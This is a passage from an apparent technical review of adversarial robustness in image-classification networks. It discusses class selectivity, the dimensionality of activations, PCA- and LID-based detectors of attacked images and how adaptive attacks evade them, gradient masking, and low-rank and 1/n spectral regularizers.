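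Dead units cause a different problem in ResNet20. Leavitt and Morcos reported in the earlier paper that raising selectivity killed units in that network, roughly in proportion to α, but not in ResNet18. Because dead units lower the component fraction, the high-selectivity ResNet20 could appear lower-dimensional even if its live units were as varied as before.

Using a leaky ReLU, which lets a small part of each negative sum through, reduced the share of dead units to zero. Accuracy still fell sharply as selectivity rose, so dead units weren't the reason for the loss. Measuring dimensionality in the leaky networks would show whether dead units were the reason for the lower fractions.

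The 20 copies at each α have the same training objective, but their component fractions differ slightly by chance, which allows another test. If higher early-layer dimensionality makes a network more vulnerable to attack, then among copies with the same α, those with the highest fractions should tend to be the most vulnerable, after controlling for gradient size. A null result would be hard to interpret, because Richter and colleagues found that these fractions barely change from one run to the next. Training networks with a penalty on dimensionality itself would be a more direct test.

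### Selectivity after robust training

If selectivity affects robustness, training a network to be robust might affect its selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos tested this with a training method for each kind of perturbation. AugMix, which mixes several randomly altered copies of each training image and improves performance on corruptions, lowered mean selectivity. Training on PGD attacks raised it. Both results match the pattern from the regularizer, although neither training method explicitly targeted selectivity.

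Including the units that die during PGD training, with an index of zero, lowers this average and would hide part of the increase. Excluding them could create a spurious increase. If mostly less selective units died, the mean of the remaining units would be higher even if none of them had become more selective.

*Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (2022) found a related effect in the last layer before the class scores of a ResNet-18. In an ordinary network, attacked images activated channels that count against the correct class. Adversarial training strengthened the channels that support the class and suppressed the others. For classes that the adversarially trained network defended well, such as automobiles, the most active channels also tended to have the largest weights in the final layer. This is consistent with higher selectivity after PGD training, but it concerns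 one layer, whereas Leavitt and Morcos averaged over the whole network.

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* reports that adversarial training reduces the ℓ1 norm of the input gradients and concentrates them on fewer pixels. Even a small training ε had this effect, and clean accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training. PGD training therefore changes both selectivity and gradient size, as the regularizer did. The smaller gradients may explain the robustness, and the higher selectivity may be only a by-product of the training.

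### Later evidence on selectivity

Later papers have mostly cited these results without repeating the experiments. For example, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) reports both directions of the robustness result when it discusses whether selective units are useful, but adds no new experiment.

The closest follow-up, which shares both authors with the original study, is *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023). It used the same regularizer on ResNet-50 and the full ImageNet dataset. Selectivity in the early and middle layers rose steeply in the first epoch of training, then fell over the next few. A strong penalty on selectivity in those layers (α = −20) made the final network much less accurate when applied from the start of training, but barely changed accuracy when it began after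 the first epoch or later.

Ranadive and colleagues didn't measure robustness or dimensionality, but their result suggests a way to remove one of the confounding differences in the original experiment. Starting the regularizer after the first epoch would lower selectivity while leaving clean accuracy almost unchanged. The earlier benefits may not carry over to larger datasets, however. At α = −1, the setting that had raised ResNet18's accuracy by 2 points on Tiny ImageNet, they saw little difference in accuracy on ImageNet.

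Evidence from another line of research suggests the opposite about corruptions. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied monosemantic features, each of which responds to a single consistent concept. They trained ResNet-18 on unlabelled images from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and then trained a linear classifier on the network's output features. They made the features more monosemantic in two ways. In one, they forbade negative feature values during the first stage of training, which leaves each feature active almost only for images of one class. In the other, they passed the trained features through a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses them using only a few active units at a time.

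Both kinds of monosemantic features gave better accuracy on noisy images than ordinary features, and the advantage grew as the noise got stronger. They also helped when the training labels were wrong. With 90% of the labels scrambled, accuracy was 34.4% with ordinary features, 45.9% with the autoencoder features and 48.1% with the non-negative features. With correct labels, all three accuracies were within a percentage point, so differences in clean accuracy can't explain these gains.

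Features that respond to one class are highly selective, so from Leavitt and Morcos's results we would expect them to do worse on noisy images. Zhang and colleagues' results may differ because they changed only the features that feed the classifier, while Leavitt and Morcos changed every convolutional layer. Ranadive and colleagues found that the location of selective units matters for clean accuracy. In a trained ResNet-50, removing the most selective units from early and middle layers reduced clean accuracy less than removing random units, but in the last group of layers it reduced accuracy more.

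High selectivity might therefore help near the output and hurt in earlier layers. The difference in training methods could also matter, since one uses class labels throughout and the other learns its features without them. Applying the selectivity regularizer to early and late layers separately, and measuring accuracy on corrupted inputs each time, would test whether the effect of selectivity depends on the layer. In their earlier paper, Leavitt and Morcos restricted the regularizer to the first or last three layers and got results similar to those for the whole network, but they measured only clean accuracy.

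## The directions of perturbations and the detection of perturbed inputs

Two perturbations with the same size and the same change dimensionality can affect a network's accuracy very differently if they lie in different directions.

### Projecting changes onto clean components

In the earlier example of a two-unit layer, suppose images 1 and 3 are cats, images 2 and 4 are dogs, and the network classifies an image as "cat" whenever unit A is more active than unit B. The table gives two sets of changes to the activations (A, B).

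| Image | Along the first clean component | Along the second clean component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (cat) | −1.5, −1.5 | −1.5, 1.5 |
| 2 (dog) | −1.5, −1.5 | 1.5, −1.5 |
| 3 (cat) | 1.5, 1.5 | −1.5, 1.5 |
| 4 (dog) | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, −1.5 |

Both sets have a total variance of 4.5 and need one component. The changes along the first clean component alter none of the network's answers, while those along the second alter all four.

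To measure this difference, we project each change δᵢ onto the clean components v₁, v₂, … and add up the squared coefficients:

shareⱼ = Σᵢ (vⱼᵀδᵢ)² / Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖²

The shares add up to 1. Random noise of equal variance in all d inputs gives each component a share of about 1/d, so 1/d is the baseline for comparison. We can also divide each coefficient by the clean data's standard deviation along that component, which shows how unusual the change is. In the example, the change is 0.5 standard deviations along the first component and 1.5 along the second.

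The same formula can give different results for pixels and for activations, so the two results aren't interchangeable. Suppose images vary along two pixel patterns, with variances of 100 and 1. One unit multiplies the first pattern by 0.1 and another multiplies the second by 5, so the units have variances of 1 and 25. A perturbation along the second pattern then lies entirely in the lowest-variance component of the images but entirely in the highest-variance component of the activations.

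### Where attacks lie among image components

*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, a 2024 thesis, measured these shares in pixel space for 12 networks trained on small colour images. For each of 10,000 images per network, it used a version of DeepFool to find a nearby point on the decision boundary. DeepFool is an attack that looks for the smallest change to an image that changes the network's classification.

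| Image components | Share of the perturbation |
|---|---|
| Top (first 70% of image variance) | Less than about 1% combined |
| Middle (next 29%) | Highest per component |
| Lowest (last 1%) | About 40–80% combined, but little per component |

The large combined share in the lowest components partly reflects how many of them there are. In CIFAR-10, roughly 650 of the 3,072 components account for 99% of the variance, so nearly 80% of random noise would fall in the rest. If the top group has 15 components, only 0.5% of the noise would fall there. The peak in the middle is more informative, since random noise would have no peak.

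The thesis also summed absolute coefficients instead of squared ones, which gives more weight to groups of many small coefficients. If one component has a coefficient of 10 and 100 others have 0.1 each, the small ones make up half the sum of absolute values but only 1% of the sum of squares. The thesis then scaled each perturbation so that its largest coefficient was 1, which gives perturbations spread over many components more weight in the average. Both choices probably raise the combined share of the lowest components.

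Attacks can also use the top components. In the thesis, a search for the decision boundary along only the three to eight leading components found points that changed the answer, but the perturbations were clearly visible.

One reason why small attacks don't follow the main variation in the images is that they follow the network's gradients. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, derive the smallest change that closes the gap m between the correct logit and its nearest rival, treating the network as linear near the image:

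δ = m w / ‖w‖²

Here w is the gradient of the rival logit minus the gradient of the correct logit. The variance of the images doesn't appear in the formula and affects the result only through what the network has learned.

Liu and colleagues also show that each gradient used by an attack lies in a space with no more dimensions than there are classes, or at most ten for CIFAR-10. The space changes from image to image and from step to step, so a set of attacks can span more than ten components. PGD under an L∞ limit also takes the sign of the gradient, which usually moves the step out of this space.

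Their experiments treated each colour channel of an image as a matrix and compared its singular values before and after an attack. On ImageNet, about 70% of the relative changes were close to zero. This result describes patterns within single images, not the number of directions needed across a dataset.

Jere, Herbig and colleagues (2020, first released in 2019) also applied PCA to single images in *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples*. They treated the 224 rows of an ImageNet picture as separate observations and rebuilt the picture from its leading components. They recorded how many components the network needed to settle on its final prediction, and the probability of that prediction at that point. A classifier trained on these two numbers separated attacked from clean images with 94.8% accuracy on average when the attack and network matched those in training, and 93.4%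 when tested across three attacks and three networks.

The components in this study aren't comparable with those in the thesis, and Jere and colleagues didn't measure the share of the perturbation in each one. Their result still suggests that the wrong answers depend on different image detail from the right ones. However, an image that has only just crossed the decision boundary may lose its new label when the reconstruction removes almost any detail, so the number of components may reflect closeness to the boundary more than the direction of the attack. Attacks that push images well past the boundary would help distinguish between these explanations. Jere and colleagues didn't test attacks designed to evade their detector.

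### Detection with low-variance components

If attacks put unusual weight on low-variance components, a detector could look for that weight. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) divided each pixel-space coefficient by its standard deviation on clean images and used the variance of the last coefficients as a score. For CIFAR-10, they used the coefficients from the 2,500th onward.

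They reported an AUROC (the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one) of 100% for FGSM on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. For an iterative attack, it was 100%, 92.8% and 92.4% respectively. They also tried to evade the detector with an attack designed to keep the score within its normal range. This attack failed on every MNIST digit and 92% of the CIFAR-10 images.

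In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) traced the MNIST result to the images' border pixels. These are almost always zero, so the last 74 components account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. Dividing by such a small standard deviation produces an enormous score for any change at the border, even one caused by a speck of dust in the margin of a scanned digit.

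On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and attacked images. Their attack searches for the smallest successful change, whereas FGSM changes every pixel by the full ε, which may explain why Hendrycks and Gimpel found a difference. Carlini and Wagner also evaded the detector on MNIST by changing only the leading components. The earlier evasion attempt had failed because of its search method, not because no such attacks existed.

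A related defence removes the low-variance principal components. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 small, fully connected networks on MNIST, each using a different number of leading components. The most robust used 25, and fooling it required changes nearly three times as large as fooling the network that used all 784. But it was still easier to fool than almost any ordinary convolutional network, and projecting images onto the leading components didn't make a convolutional network more robust. Attacks can therefore succeed without the low-variance components.

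Carlini and Wagner also tested a detector, proposed by Li and colleagues, that applies PCA to the activations of convolutional layers instead of to pixels. Its first stage had caught 80% of attacks on ImageNet without rejecting any clean images. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10, the first stage caught only 56% and wrongly rejected 40% of clean images, even though they had trained it on examples of that attack.

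### Detection with local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proposed that attacked images lie in regions of higher dimension than clean ones. Like TwoNN, their measure uses ratios of distances between neighbours, but it gives a separate estimate for each input:

LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σᵢ ln( rᵢ / r_k ) ]⁻¹

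Here rᵢ is the distance from x to its ith nearest neighbour among a batch of clean images, measured in one layer's activations. The sum runs over the k nearest neighbours. The estimate is high when these neighbours are all about equally far from x.

The dimensionality estimate can be high even when the surrounding data are low-dimensional. Suppose a point on a line has neighbours on one side at distances 1, 2 and 3, which gives an estimate of about 2. If we move the point 5 units perpendicular to the line, the distances become 5.10, 5.39 and 5.83, and the estimate rises to 14, although the neighbours still lie on a line. The measure may therefore detect attacked images because they have moved away from the clean data, not because they have entered a higher-dimensional region.

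Ma and colleagues computed the estimate at every layer, usually with 20 neighbours from a batch of 100 images, and trained a logistic regression to separate attacked images from clean and randomly perturbed ones. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 82.4% for a one-step gradient attack and 98.9% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. A detector trained only on the one-step attack scored between 82% and 93% on four others, which suggested that the attacks had something in common.

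They also tried to evade the detector by adding its score to the attack's loss. When the detector used every layer, it caught all of these attacks. Athalye and colleagues point out that the attack could change an image by any amount, so its failure was a sign that the search had got stuck. The gradient reflects distances to the image's current neighbours, which change as the image moves.

Athalye and colleagues evaded the detector without using its score. They made the network more confident in the wrong answer while keeping each pixel change within 0.015, or about four brightness levels. The network's accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector classified 97% of the attacked images as clean, compared with 98% of unmodified images. They therefore questioned whether high local dimensionality is a property of attacks in general or a by-product of certain attack methods.

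Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, tested whether training on more confident attacks improves detection. A parameter κ sets how far the wrong logit must exceed all the others. They also tested EAD, an attack that limits both the sum of the absolute pixel changes and the sum of their squares. The table gives the share of attacks detected on CIFAR-10.

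| Attack | Trained on the same attack and κ | Trained on the same attack, mixed κ |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 0 | 89.2% | 44.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 20 | 43.2% | 42.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 40 | 40.4% | 41.7% |
| EAD, κ = 0 | 42.9% | 42.9% |

A detector trained on the same attack it was tested on still missed most of the high-confidence examples. Mixing confidence levels lowered detection of the easiest attack and barely changed the rest. Some of the drop in detection rate between κ = 0 and κ = 20 may come from the detector's threshold, since the AUROC fell less sharply, from 99.1% to 83.2%.

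Lu and colleagues also report low detection rates for attacks transferred from another network. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught only 1% of the transferred Carlini–Wagner images at κ = 0, but the network still classified 96% of them correctly, so most of the images the detector missed were harmless. The MNIST result is stronger evidence that the detector misses harmful attacks. With EAD at κ = 40, the detector caught about 31% of the images, and the network classified fewer than 2% correctly.

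### Attackers who know the detector

The detection rate on known attacks is an average over the examples a researcher happened to generate. Even if a detector catches 99.9% of them, an attacker who can find one change per image that gets past it fools the network every time. A network with a detector is robust on an image only if every allowed change either leaves the answer correct or triggers the detector. Athalye and colleagues note that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, since one successful evasion is enough to refute a defence.

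The same caution applies to Leavitt and Morcos's finding that attacks cause higher-dimensional activation changes than corruptions do. Their PGD attack did not include a constraint to keep those changes low-dimensional. Researchers could add a penalty for changes outside a few chosen directions and see whether the attack still works. If it does, the high dimensionality comes from the attack method and isn't necessary for fooling the network.

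Some recent detectors have been tested against attackers who know how they work. *SpaNN* (2025), which looks for adversarial patches in images, found that an attack adapted to evade its detector became less effective at fooling the network. The same attack also evaded other detectors, although it wasn't designed for them. These results concern patches, which are visible and cover a limited area, so they may not apply to small changes across a whole image.

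Vashagh and Razavi-Far (*GraphRectify*, 2026) built a detector from activations at several stages of a network and adapted it to work on other networks. They tested with four attacks that targeted the classifier and the detector together. Across all their tests, the adapted detector had a higher AUROC than one trained from scratch on the new network. This supports reusing detectors, but the comparison doesn't show how often a determined attacker succeeds.

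Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) report that rate directly in *Learning to Verify*. They trained a second network, the verifier, to check the classifier's answers, and compared it with two detectors that use the classifier's activations. One is a logistic regression, and the other measures the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far the activations lie from typical values relative to their normal spread. The table shows how many successful attacks on the classifier also got past each detector when thresholds were set to reject about 5% of clean images.

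| Detector and attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | STL-10 (objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, L∞ PGD | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance, L∞ PGD | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Verifier, L∞ PGD | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Verifier, L2 attack | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

The L2 attack limits the overall length of the change instead of the change to each pixel. The verifier hadn't trained on such attacks and offered almost no protection against them on two of the three datasets.

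The verifier's success against PGD came from training it on attacks rather than from a reliable difference between clean and attacked activations. During training, Vashagh and Razavi-Far used each class's typical activation patterns to generate attacks that looked more like clean images inside the classifier. Without this step, fewer attacks got past the verifier on CIFAR-10 (51.1% instead of 57.2%), although it was also less accurate on clean images. In a separate comparison, removing the training on attacks raised the share of attacks that got past it from 53.8% to 99.8%.

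## Training networks to have lower- or higher-dimensional activations

Leavitt and Morcos changed the dimensionality of activations only as a side effect of changing class selectivity. Other researchers have added a term to the training loss that acts directly on the spread of the activations. One group pushed networks towards fewer dimensions and another towards more, and both reported that their networks resisted attacks better than ordinary ones.

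### A low-rank regularizer

Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, wanted a layer's activations to lie close to a subspace with at most r dimensions. The obvious method, keeping only the r largest singular values of the activation matrix during training, may not achieve this. Training uses a small batch of images at a time, and each batch could fit a different subspace, so the activations for the whole dataset could still spread in many directions. This method also doesn't show how to change the weights that produce the activations.

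Their regularizer avoids both problems with an auxiliary matrix W, which has one row and one column per unit. The network never uses W to make predictions, so it can be discarded after training. Each training step has four parts:

1. Add a learned shift b to each image's activations aᵢ and multiply the result by Wᵀ. Because W has rank r, the output lies in an r-dimensional subspace.
2. Compute the reconstruction loss, (1/n) Σᵢ ‖Wᵀ(aᵢ + b) − (aᵢ + b)‖², which is small if the activations were already close to that subspace.
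3. Compute the norm loss, (1/n) Σᵢ |1 − ‖aᵢ‖|, which keeps the length of each activation vector near 1.
4. Adjust the network, W and b to lower these two losses and the usual classification loss. Then replace W with the nearest matrix of rank r, by keeping its r largest singular values.

Every batch uses the same W, so the activations for all the images have to fit the same subspace. In the two-unit layer with the eigenspectrum (18, 2), the best rank-one W projects each point onto the diagonal, leaving a reconstruction loss of 2, the variance of the discarded component. Halving every activation would cut this loss to 0.5 without changing either component's share of the variance. Sanyal and colleagues added the norm loss because they found that networks did shrink their activations in this way.

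They placed the regularizer just before the final layer, where ResNet18 has 512 units and ResNet50 has 2,048, and set r to 100. In a second version of ResNet18, they added a second regularizer before the last group of convolutional layers, which receives 16,384 activations, and set r to 500 there. To save computation, they projected W only once every ten steps and used an approximate method. They trained all the networks only on clean images.

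### Signs of gradient masking

The table shows the accuracy of the two ResNet50 networks on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack. Both classified 95.4% of clean images correctly.

| ε | Ordinary network, white-box | Low-rank network, white-box | Low-rank network, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 31.0% | 78.5% | 56.8% |
| 10/255 | 21.8% | 78.1% | 47.5% |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 77.0% | 28.0% |
| 20/255 | 4.5% | 76.6% | 20.6% |

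Sanyal and colleagues made the black-box images by attacking the ordinary ResNet50, and tested the low-rank network on them because they thought its low-rank structure might mask gradients. A white-box attacker could use the same images, so the low-rank network's robust accuracy at 16/255 is at most 28.0%, not 77.0%.

The low-rank network's white-box figures also barely depend on ε. Raising ε from 8/255 to 20/255 allows much larger perturbations, but the low-rank network lost only 1.9 percentage points, while the ordinary one lost 26.5. Together with the stronger black-box attack, this is good evidence that the low-rank ResNet50's gradients were masked.

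Sanyal and colleagues instead treat the black-box results as evidence for the regularizer, since 28.0% is still well above the ordinary network's 7.8%. But attacks usually weaken when they transfer to another network. A fairer comparison would be a second ordinary ResNet50 trained from different random weights, which might also score well above 7.8% on transferred images.

They also note that the low-rank ResNet50 was much more robust than the low-rank ResNet18, and link this to an earlier finding that more complex networks are more robust. At 8/255, white-box accuracy was 78.5% for ResNet50 and 31.3% for ResNet18. But ResNet18 did slightly better under the black-box attack, with 60.8% against 56.8%, so ResNet50's apparent advantage is probably another result of masking.

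On ResNet18, white-box PGD attacks were stronger than black-box ones, as is usual, and the benefit of regularization was much smaller. At 8/255, accuracy rose from 26.7% in the ordinary network to 31.3% with one regularized layer and 37.6% with two. ResNet18 still showed signs of masking under DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that fools the network. To fool the network with one regularized layer on 99% of images, white-box DeepFool needed changes averaging 17% of an image's length, but transferred changes of 4.7% were enough. Changes of 1.6% fooled the ordinary network, so the apparent gain shrinks from about elevenfold to threefold.

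The PGD attack was also weak against the ordinary networks. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019), in *Truth or Backpropaganda*, tested an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the same ε of 8/255 and the same number of steps, and its accuracy fell to 0.00%. It kept 32.0% accuracy only when they reduced ε to 1/255. An attack that leaves an ordinary ResNet-18 with 26.7% accuracy at 8/255 is therefore missing many changes that would cause errors, perhaps because of its step size.

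Sanyal and colleagues themselves found one reason that successful attacks can be missed. In a low-rank ResNet, some images that PGD had pushed into a wrong class returned to the correct class after more steps. If only the final step is checked, the attack is recorded as failing on these images, even though it had succeeded at an earlier step.

### Low rank without the attack results

Adding random noise doesn't require gradients, so gradient masking can't explain an improvement on noisy images. Sanyal and colleagues added strong Gaussian noise to a random 40% of pixels and found that regularizing one layer raised accuracy from 57.7% to 75.1% in ResNet18 and from 69.7% to 75.1% in ResNet50. With noise on 60% of pixels, the gains were 6 and 8 points.

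Leavitt and Morcos's results might lead us to expect the opposite, since their networks with higher-dimensional activations did better on corrupted images. But the two studies changed different layers. In Leavitt and Morcos's ResNet18, dimensionality differed only up to about the ninth layer, while Sanyal and colleagues' regularizer acted mainly near the output. Extra dimensions could help in early layers but be useless or harmful in late ones.

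Lower dimensionality may not have caused the improvement. The ordinary networks' last hidden layer already had about ten important components, far below the target rank of 100. The regularizer removed most of the small remaining variance from a layer that was already low-dimensional. The norm loss may also have contributed, and training a network with only that loss would show how much.

Another comparison in the same paper suggests that low rank alone doesn't make a network robust. Sanyal and colleagues built a low-rank linear layer into the network, in the same position and with the same rank limit. This network was no more robust than an ordinary one and sometimes less so, while the regularized networks needed about twice as much adversarial noise before they misclassified half the images. They suggest that a built-in bottleneck blocks useful gradients early in training, whereas the regularizer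 only adds to them. If so, robustness depends more on how a network reaches low rank than on the rank itself.

### Imposing a 1/n eigenspectrum

In *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020) tested the idea that a power law like the one in mouse visual cortex makes a network robust. Their regularizer compares each eigenvalue λₙ of a layer's covariance matrix with a target γₙ = κ/n:

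R = (β/N) Σₙ [ (λₙ/γₙ − 1)² + max(0, λₙ/γₙ − 1) ]

Here N is the number of units and β sets the strength of the penalty. The sum starts at the tenth eigenvalue because the mouse data followed a power law only from about that point. κ is set so that the tenth eigenvalue equals its target. If the tenth eigenvalue is 0.5, the target is 0.1 for the 50th and 0.01 for the 500th. The second term increases the penalty for eigenvalues above their targets, so an eigenvalue at twice its target adds 2 to the sum, while one at half its target adds 0.25.

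Computing eigenvalues for every batch would be slow. Nassar and colleagues therefore found the eigenvectors once per epoch, using the full training set, and measured each batch's variance along those fixed directions. This works only if the network changes slowly, so they used a low learning rate.

Their simplest network had one hidden layer of 2,000 units and classified MNIST digits. With the regularizer, its eigenspectrum followed 1/n closely. The regularized network needed many more components than an ordinary one to account for 90% of the variance, as expected from the long tail of a 1/n spectrum. It was also significantly more robust to FGSM and PGD, again without training on any attacks.

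Higher dimensionality therefore accompanied greater robustness, but the PGD attack may have been too weak to test this well. Nassar and colleagues' PGD formula moves each pixel by 0.01 times its gradient, whereas the usual version uses only the gradient's sign. If a pixel's gradient is about 0.01, 40 such steps move it by only 0.004, even if the limit ε is much larger. A network with small gradients would therefore look robust to this attack even if larger changes could easily fool it. The FGSM result offers some reassurance, but black-box attacks on the same networks would be a stronger check.

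It is also uncertain whether the theory supports the 1/n target for these networks. In the theory, a representation is smooth only if the eigenvalues of an infinitely wide layer fall faster than n^−(1 + 2/d), where d is the dimension of the set of inputs. Nassar and colleagues assumed that d was large enough to make the exponent close to 1. If d were 10, the eigenvalues would have to fall faster than n^−1.2, so a 1/n spectrum would be too flat.

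### Whitening and deeper networks

Nassar and colleagues next tried the regularizer on two deeper networks. One had three fully connected hidden layers of 1,000 units each, and the other had two convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer. In some experiments they also whitened the second hidden layer, transforming its activations so that every component had equal variance. This gives the highest possible component count.

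| Network | Change | Robustness to FGSM and PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Whiten the second layer | Lower |
| Fully connected | Whiten the second layer, 1/n in the last | Still low |
| Fully connected | 1/n in the last layer only | No change |
| Fully connected | 1/n in every layer | Higher |
| Convolutional | 1/n in the last layer only | Higher |
| Convolutional | 1/n in every layer | Higher, about the same as last layer only |

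In the fully connected network, pushing every layer's spectrum towards 1/n improved robustness, but spreading one layer's variance evenly over all its components reduced it, so robustness doesn't simply rise with the number of components. The last layer's spectrum didn't determine robustness either, since a 1/n spectrum there neither improved the ordinary network nor repaired the whitened one.

Besides raising effective dimensionality, whitening also amplifies changes along directions that originally had little variance, because it divides each component by its standard deviation. In the two-unit layer with variances of 18 and 2, whitening makes a disturbance along the second component three times larger relative to one along the first. In a layer of 1,000 units, the largest components can have thousands of times more variance than the smallest, so the relative amplification is greater. An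 attacker can use the amplified directions, so amplification may explain the fragility better than dimensionality does.

A comparison with another regularizer also suggests that sensitivity matters more than the shape of the spectrum. Nassar and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the image. These networks resisted attacks better than the 1/n networks, although their eigenspectra didn't follow 1/n. The gap was smaller on images with white noise, and among the convolutional networks the 1/n versions did better.

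All these experiments used MNIST, with three random seeds per setting, and the main results show the best of three values of β. The regularizer requires batches larger than the widest layer, which makes it impractical for large networks. In the earlier layers, the regularizer moved the spectrum only part of the way towards 1/n, so even the networks regularized in every layer don't fully test the proposed pattern.

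### Spectral decay in networks trained layer by layer

If the number of dimensions can't explain robustness, the rate at which the eigenspectrum decays might explain it better. Two studies examined this in networks whose layers each learn from their own loss instead of from a single loss at the output.

Jiang, Zhou and Huang (2020), in *Relationship between manifold smoothness and adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, trained networks on MNIST with up to eight layers of 200 ReLU units. They gave each layer its own classifier with fixed random weights and trained the layer to make that classifier accurate. They fitted a power-law exponent to the first ten components of each layer's activations, which accounted for more than 95% of the variance.

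The exponent rose with depth, from below 1 in the first layer to above 1 in the deeper ones, and the deeper layers were more robust to both Gaussian noise and FGSM. As the Gaussian noise increased, accuracy and the exponent fell together in the first three layers, and the relationship between them was nearly linear. Under FGSM, the relationship was not monotonic.

These correlations don't show that a steep spectrum makes a layer robust. Jiang and colleagues measured the exponent on the perturbed inputs, and noise flattens a spectrum by adding variance in every direction. If two components have variances of 10 and 1, noise that adds 1 to each lowers their ratio from 10 to 5.5. The noise could therefore lower both the exponent and the accuracy without either affecting the other.

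The comparison between layers has a different problem, because Jiang and colleagues added each perturbation to the layer's own input. That input is an image for the first layer and hidden activations for the others. If the hidden activations are larger than pixel values, the same ε is a smaller relative change, so the test is easier for the deeper layers.

Their results also can't separate spectral decay from dimensionality. They derive a formula for the participation ratio from the exponent, and it roughly matched their networks. A higher exponent also means a lower component count, so a correlation between robustness and the exponent would also appear for the participation ratio and the component count.

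In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) controlled the geometry of each layer more directly. They trained one layer at a time and froze it before moving on to the next. Each layer's loss had two parts:

loss = | d_F/d_B − α | + β · cross-entropy

Here d_F is the squared distance between activations for images of different classes, d_B is the squared distance within a class, and α (not a power-law exponent here) is the target ratio, slightly above 1. This ratio keeps classes apart without forcing all the images in a class onto one point.

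In their main experiments, Ren and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units on MNIST or on greyscale CIFAR-10 images reduced to 28 by 28 pixels. They perturbed the input images, so all layers were tested the same way. Over ten runs, their networks reached about the same clean accuracy as networks trained by ordinary backpropagation and lost less accuracy under FGSM attacks and Gaussian noise. Readouts from deeper layers were the most robust.

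The eigenspectra in both kinds of network followed a broken power law, with one exponent for the leading components and another for the tail. The tail decayed more slowly in the networks trained by backpropagation, and Ren and colleagues attribute those networks' fragility to this slower decay. In the layerwise networks, the entropy of the eigenspectrum, and therefore the effective rank, fell with depth.

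The difference in tails conflicts with Nassar and colleagues' result, where flattening the tail to 1/n made networks more robust. Neither spectral decay nor component count predicts robustness consistently across the two studies. A fairer test of decay would compare networks with the same component count but differently shaped spectra. The geometric loss also changes the distances between classes, which could improve robustness regardless of the tail. Because Ren and colleagues' main comparison relies on FGSM and noise, a stronger attack might narrow the gap.

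### Low-rank weights

Some papers on low-rank networks and robustness concern the rank of the weights, which differs from the dimensionality of the activations. A low-rank weight matrix gives low-rank weighted sums, but the ReLU can raise the rank, as in the earlier example of two units that compute z and −z. In a trained network, Sanyal and colleagues truncated a layer's sums to rank 100, and the activations after the ReLU still had full rank, with 6% of the variance outside the first 100 components. Full-rank weights can also produce low-dimensional activations if the layer's inputs vary in only a few directions.

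Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019), in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, claimed that adversarial training leads to low-rank, sparse weights and that such weights make a network more robust. They measured rank by dividing the sum of a weight matrix's singular values by the square root of the sum of their squares. They call this "effective rank", but it differs from Roy and Vetterli's measure. For a matrix with 16 equal singular values, it is 4.

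The evidence came from two small networks. One classified MNIST with five hidden layers of 20 units, and the other was a convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. Adversarial training clearly lowered the effective rank of the first network's input weights, but the effect was weaker in the convolutional network. Penalizing the sum of the singular values and the sum of the absolute weights made both networks harder to fool, but adversarial training helped more. The strongest penalty also lowered clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 90.4% to 84.0%.

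Goldblum and colleagues tested both claims on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. Their RankMin procedure repeatedly replaces the weights with low-rank approximations and retrains the network, while RankMax clips the singular values to make them more equal. They applied each procedure to networks with ordinary and adversarial training, then attacked the resulting networks with 20-step PGD.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ε = 1/255 | ε = 8/255 |
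|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.66% | 31.98% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, higher rank | 93.66% | 22.01% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, lower rank | 94.44% | 31.53% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 79.37% | 74.27% | 35.38% |
| Adversarial, higher rank | 80.00% | 74.92% | 35.55% |
| Adversarial, lower rank | 78.34% | 73.19% | 33.68% |

Promoting high rank slightly improved the adversarially trained network, with a gain of 0.17 percentage points at 8/255. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error of each accuracy is about 0.5 points, so this gain could be due to chance. Lower rank reduced accuracy by 1.7 points, and by 2.0 points in a version of the network without shortcut connections. With ordinary training, higher rank made the network less robust at 1/255. These results are evidence against the claim that low-rank weights generally help, but they don't show that high-rank weights do.

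The penalties in Langenberg and colleagues' experiments shrink the weights as well as lowering their rank. Smaller weights usually mean smaller gradients, which could account for the improved robustness. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects by fixing the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of each weight matrix. Pushing the weights towards low rank then reduced robust accuracy.

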